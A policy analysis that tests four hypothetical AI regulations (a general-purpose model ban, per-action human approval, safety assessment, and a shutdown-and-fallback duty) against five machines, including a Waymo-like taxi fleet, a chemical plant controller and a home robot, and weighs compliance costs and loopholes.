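- **Model ban:** A robot or driverless vehicle may not use a general-purpose model to choose its actions. Vermeer and colleagues suggested this for AGI, but the version here covers the general-purpose models that companies already sell.
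- **Approval:** A person must approve each action an AI takes on critical infrastructure before it happens. This is California's SB 833 without its exception for disruptive approvals.
- **Assessment:** A system needs a safety assessment before sale or use only if it is new or has changed significantly. This follows the EU's AI Act, but it covers every machine that a learned model helps to control, and it exempts individual machines rather than product types.
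- **Removal:** Whoever uses an AI must be able to switch it off, return to human or simpler control within a reasonable time, and test that fallback every year. It comes from Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), the version of the Right to Compute Act that still had a shutdown duty.

The taxi fleet resembles Waymo's. The plant controller resembles the one at Yokkaichi but sets its valves every second, an invented interval. The pump works like Control-IQ, which uses equations that engineers wrote, and the factory arm uses a neural network to find the seam it welds. The home robot has wheels and one arm, and a general-purpose model in a data centre selects its actions.

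No court or regulator has applied these rules to these machines, so the outcomes given here are reasoned inferences. A different reading of one definition would change several of these outcomes.

| Rule | System | Covered? | Spared as existing? | Cheapest compliance | What stops otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ban | Taxi fleet | Arguably | No | Show that the onboard models are specialised for driving | Driverless rides, until the company retrains the software |
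| Model ban | Plant controller | No | No need | None | Nothing |
| Model ban | Insulin pump | No | No need | None | Nothing |
| Model ban | Factory arm | Yes, but it already complies | No need | None | Nothing |
| Model ban | Home robot | Yes | No | Switch to narrow models for a few chores | The robot |
| Approval | Taxi fleet | Perhaps, as transport | No | Put a driver in each car | Driverless rides |
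| Approval | Plant controller | Yes | No | Let it only advise, at a pace people can follow | AI control of the valves |
| Approval | Insulin pump | Probably not | No need | None | Nothing |
| Approval | Factory arm | Only in a critical factory | No | Have a worker approve each weld path | Learned corrections to the path |
| Approval | Home robot | No | No need | None | Nothing |
| Assessment | Taxi fleet | Yes | Yes, until a significant update | None at first | Nothing at first; later, the unassessed update |
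| Assessment | Plant controller | Yes | Yes, until a significant change | None at first | Nothing unless it changes |
| Assessment | Insulin pump | Only if its dosing is learned | Yes, until a significant change | None at first | Nothing unless it changes |
| Assessment | Factory arm | Yes | Yes, until a significant change | None at first | Nothing unless it changes |
| Assessment | Home robot | Yes | Yes, until its model changes significantly | Arrange for the supplier to keep the current model | The robot, if the supplier retires that model |
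| Removal | Taxi fleet | Yes | No | Park the cars and send staff to collect them | Driverless rides |
| Removal | Plant controller | Yes | No | Practise manual control every year | AI control, because no tested fallback exists |
| Removal | Insulin pump | Only if its dosing is learned | No | Keep the preset flow up to date | Automated dosing |
| Removal | Factory arm | Yes | No | Keep and test a fixed path | Learned corrections to the path |
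| Removal | Home robot | Yes | No | Add an off switch that first puts down any load | The robot |

### What a ban on general-purpose models leaves alone

The model ban would clearly require a change to only one of the five machines, the home robot. The plant controller and the pump aren't robots, and the arm's neural network does a single job. The ban probably wouldn't affect most other machines now in use either, since companies have only recently begun selling robots that run on general-purpose models. It also wouldn't cover a front-door lock that Alexa+ can open, because a lock isn't a robot.

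The taxi fleet is harder to classify than it looks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a model, trained with Google's general-purpose model Gemini, that gives the driving software hints about unusual scenes. In an example from Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a vehicle is burning ahead, and the hint can prompt the car to turn around or take another route even though the lanes may look clear. According to Waymo, such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at spatial reasoning, so a faster system that combines camera, lidar and radar data handles the immediate driving.

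A regulator could argue that the hints help choose the car's path and that a descendant of Gemini is therefore part of the controller. Waymo could reasonably reply that it trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and uses them to train smaller "student" models for driving. Vermeer and colleagues would let an AGI generate the narrow AI that a robot runs, so a small driving model with a general-purpose teacher should also be legal under their proposal.

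If Waymo lost that argument, it couldn't just remove the hints, because the component that plans the car's path uses them together with the fast system's output. Waymo would probably have to retrain the software without the hints and test it again, and the cars might then handle rare events less well.

The makers of home robots could use the same teacher-and-student method to replace a general-purpose model with a smaller one that only does household chores. But it is hard to tell whether a model that can do forty chores is still narrow. A list of permitted tasks would be easier to enforce than a definition of generality, but it would make the robots less useful to customers.

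The table is also based on the assumption that a model in a data centre counts as part of the robot's controller. The proposal by Vermeer and colleagues refers to the operating systems that control robots. A manufacturer could put narrow software on the robot and have a general-purpose model send it instructions such as "pick up the cup". If that arrangement were legal, the ban might not stop any of the five machines.

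### Approving limits instead of actions

The plant controller is supposed to act every second, or 86,400 times a day. If an operator took five seconds to approve each action, a day's approvals would take 120 hours. Hiring fifteen people to share the work wouldn't solve the problem, because each action would still wait five seconds.

The company could comply literally by turning the controller into an adviser that recommends valve settings every 15 minutes. Operators could manage the resulting 96 recommendations a day, and Yokkaichi's staff worked with an advisory version for six months. But the AI would no longer respond to sudden rain any faster than the operators it replaced, and the plant might lose some of the steam savings.

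Letting operators approve limits makes more sense. At the start of each shift, they could approve a target level for the liquid and the furthest each valve may move, and conventional software would block any command outside those limits. That would take three approvals a day. An operator who doubted the AI could narrow the range or refuse to start it, so approving limits would be more meaningful than clicking to approve every command.

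The limits have to cover total movement as well as each step. A controller allowed to move a valve by 3% a second can take it from closed to fully open in 34 seconds without breaking the limit on each step. A second limit might hold the valve within 10% of its position at the start of the hour unless an operator approves more. Engineers would have to choose these figures for each process.

SB 833 made an exception where approval would be disruptive, relying on periodic review instead. The text reproduced by CalMatters sets no interval for these reviews. A review can reveal that a controller is drifting, but only after the valves have moved. If a bad setting could release poisonous gas, people should approve the controller's limits beforehand and review what happened afterward.

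It is less clear whether a taxi fleet counts as critical infrastructure. California's bill listed transport systems, but only those so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on public health, safety or economic security. Passengers can usually travel another way, but a fleet that stalls in the road can delay ambulances, so a regulator might decide it qualifies.

If the rule did apply, remote staff couldn't approve each braking decision in time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median delay between its cars and its remote staff as about 150 milliseconds each way for American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 50 km/h, had 9 metres to spare when a pedestrian stepped out. Exchanging a picture and an answer with an American centre would use 4.2 of those metres, leaving the staff member about a third of a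 second to decide. Staff abroad would have about a seventh of a second.

Waymo also has too few staff. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Even with one agent per car, the agents would have been too slow in an emergency. Under the literal rule, only a driver in the car could prevent a dangerous action, and perhaps even a driver could not, because the driver would correct the software's actions rather than approve them.

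Waymo's cars already work within something like approved limits. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) explains that they drive without a human driver only in mapped areas where the company has tested them, and that widespread snow or ice restricts them. A separate layer of software checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. A regulator could approve the area and those limits in advance. But the checking layer uses AI too, so the regulator would need evidence that it doesn't fail in the same situations as the software it checks.

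Health care was on California's list, but losing one pump would not debilitate the state. If lawmakers did apply the rule to pumps, a patient would have to approve 96 decisions during an eight-hour night, because the pump makes a new calculation every five minutes. Patients and their doctors already choose the background flow and other settings in advance, which is a more sensible use of human judgement.

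Approval of each action could work for the factory arm if its camera scans the part before welding starts. But if the arm made one weld every 30 seconds (an invented rate), a worker would have to approve 960 paths in an eight-hour shift and would probably stop looking closely. An approved limit on how far the arm can move from its programmed path, such as 5 millimetres, would require less attention and do more to prevent a collision.

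### Which existing systems an assessment rule reaches first

An assessment rule does not immediately affect any of the five systems. It later applies to the machines that change most, whether or not they are the most dangerous.

A rule triggered by significant changes would probably apply to the taxis first. Waymo's software flags poor driving, and the company uses those cases to create better examples, retrain the driving model and test the result in simulation. Eventually one of these updates would count as a significant change. The plant controller could run for decades without such a change, even though a failure at a chemical plant might do more harm than a taxi crash.

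Adding new cars could also end the fleet's software exemption in practice. Suppose Waymo has 4,000 exempt cars and adds 1,000 that need assessed software. It could maintain two versions, but it would have to test every fix twice, so it would probably install the assessed version on the whole fleet. The old cars would then get better software without the law requiring it, but they would keep their old brakes and sensors. A chemical company with one distillation column has no growing fleet, so it wouldn't have this reason to install assessed software.

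The home robot could lose its exemption whenever the supplier replaced the robot's AI model with a much more capable one. One household can't persuade a large AI company to keep an old model running. The robot's manufacturer has a better chance, because it can negotiate for thousands of customers, but it would have to keep paying for the old model.

Lawmakers who wanted the plant controller assessed sooner would have to set an end date for its exemption. They could start with machines whose failure could injure many people, since assessors would struggle to examine every exempt system at once. The factory arm could wait longer if its cage and interlocks worked.

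### Returning a driverless car to human control

In a plant, returning to human control means an operator takes over the valves. A driverless car may be empty, or its passenger may be a child or have no licence, so the software has to stop the car before anyone can take over.

Waymo's Jaguars have a manual mode. To use it, someone at the car phones Waymo or presses a button on the steering wheel, and the company's staff check who is asking before they unlock the controls. Until they do, the person can't use the gears or the parking brake, or turn the car off with the power button. Opening a door, however, prevents the car from driving itself. Remote staff have little direct control. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

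This procedure works for one car at the roadside but would take much longer for a whole fleet. As an invented example, suppose Waymo sent 100 people to collect 4,000 parked cars, and each person recovered one every half hour. Collecting them all would take 20 hours. A rule that requires human control "within a reasonable time" should therefore specify whether the deadline is met when the cars have parked or when people have removed them. Parking matters more for safety, provided the cars don't block a road.

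Montana's original bill went further and required the facility to keep operating without the AI. That makes sense for a waterworks, because people can't wait a week for water. A taxi company would need thousands of drivers on standby to comply, and its passengers could use trains or other taxis instead. For a taxi fleet, it should be enough that every car can stop safely without outside help and staff can then collect it. Waymo's guide describes backup steering, braking and computing for such stops.

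Some new taxis couldn't comply with a rule that literally required a return to human control. Amazon's Zoox vehicles received federal approval on 30 July (Funk and O'Neil, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). Zoox obtained an exemption from vehicle-safety standards for a car with no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors (Axios, *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, 2026). Tesla has not sought approval for its driverless Cybercab.

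If lawmakers later required manual controls, each Zoox vehicle already on the road would need an expensive rebuild, if one were possible. If they instead required only that vehicles stop safely and be removable, a tow truck could be enough. Lawmakers who want a person to be able to drive every taxi would do better to require manual controls before these fleets grow.

### Who has to keep the fallback ready

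The plant controller already meets part of the removal duty if it works like Yokkaichi's, where operators can stop the AI and return to ordinary control. The operators may still need to practice running the column by hand. In an eight-hour drill with adjustments every 15 minutes, an operator would make 32 rounds of changes. The company would probably waste some steam, but it would find out whether newer staff could run the column without the AI.

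The factory arm falls under the duty because Montana's wording covered control "in whole or in part", and the arm's neural network partly controls where the torch goes. Without the network, the arm can return to a fixed path, which works only if each part sits in exactly the same place. A factory that threw away its clamps after installing the camera would have to buy new ones or weld by hand.

Montana's definition covers only systems based on machine learning, so the duty doesn't apply to a pump like Control-IQ. It would apply to a pump with a learned dosing model, although patients could depend just as much on either one. A rule about fallbacks would protect patients better if it covered all automated dosing and didn't mention AI.

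Extending the duty to every owner would also burden households. Montana's bill placed the duty on the "deployer", which includes an individual who uses an AI system, so the owner of a home robot would have to write a risk-management policy and review and test it every year. Few people would do this, and inspectors couldn't check every home. For consumer products, the manufacturer should carry the duty instead. It could design a way for the robot to put down a hot pan and switch off, then test it once for the whole model.

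### When one rule triggers another

Complying with one rule can end an exemption from another. If the model ban forced a manufacturer to replace the home robot's controller, that would be a significant change, and the robot would then need an assessment. The assessment would be worthwhile, because nobody would know how the robot behaved around people with its new controller.

It would make less sense to penalise the chemical plant in the same way. Suppose the removal duty led the company to install a manual control panel and change the software that hands over control of the valves. If that counted as a significant change, the company would also have to pay for an assessment of the learned controller, which had not changed. It might then argue that its old arrangements were good enough and not install the panel.

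Lawmakers could avoid this by letting a system keep its exemption after a change made only to meet a safety law, as long as the AI stays the same. The company would still have to test the panel and the handover. If it also retrained the controller or gave it more valves to control, the ordinary test for significant changes would apply.
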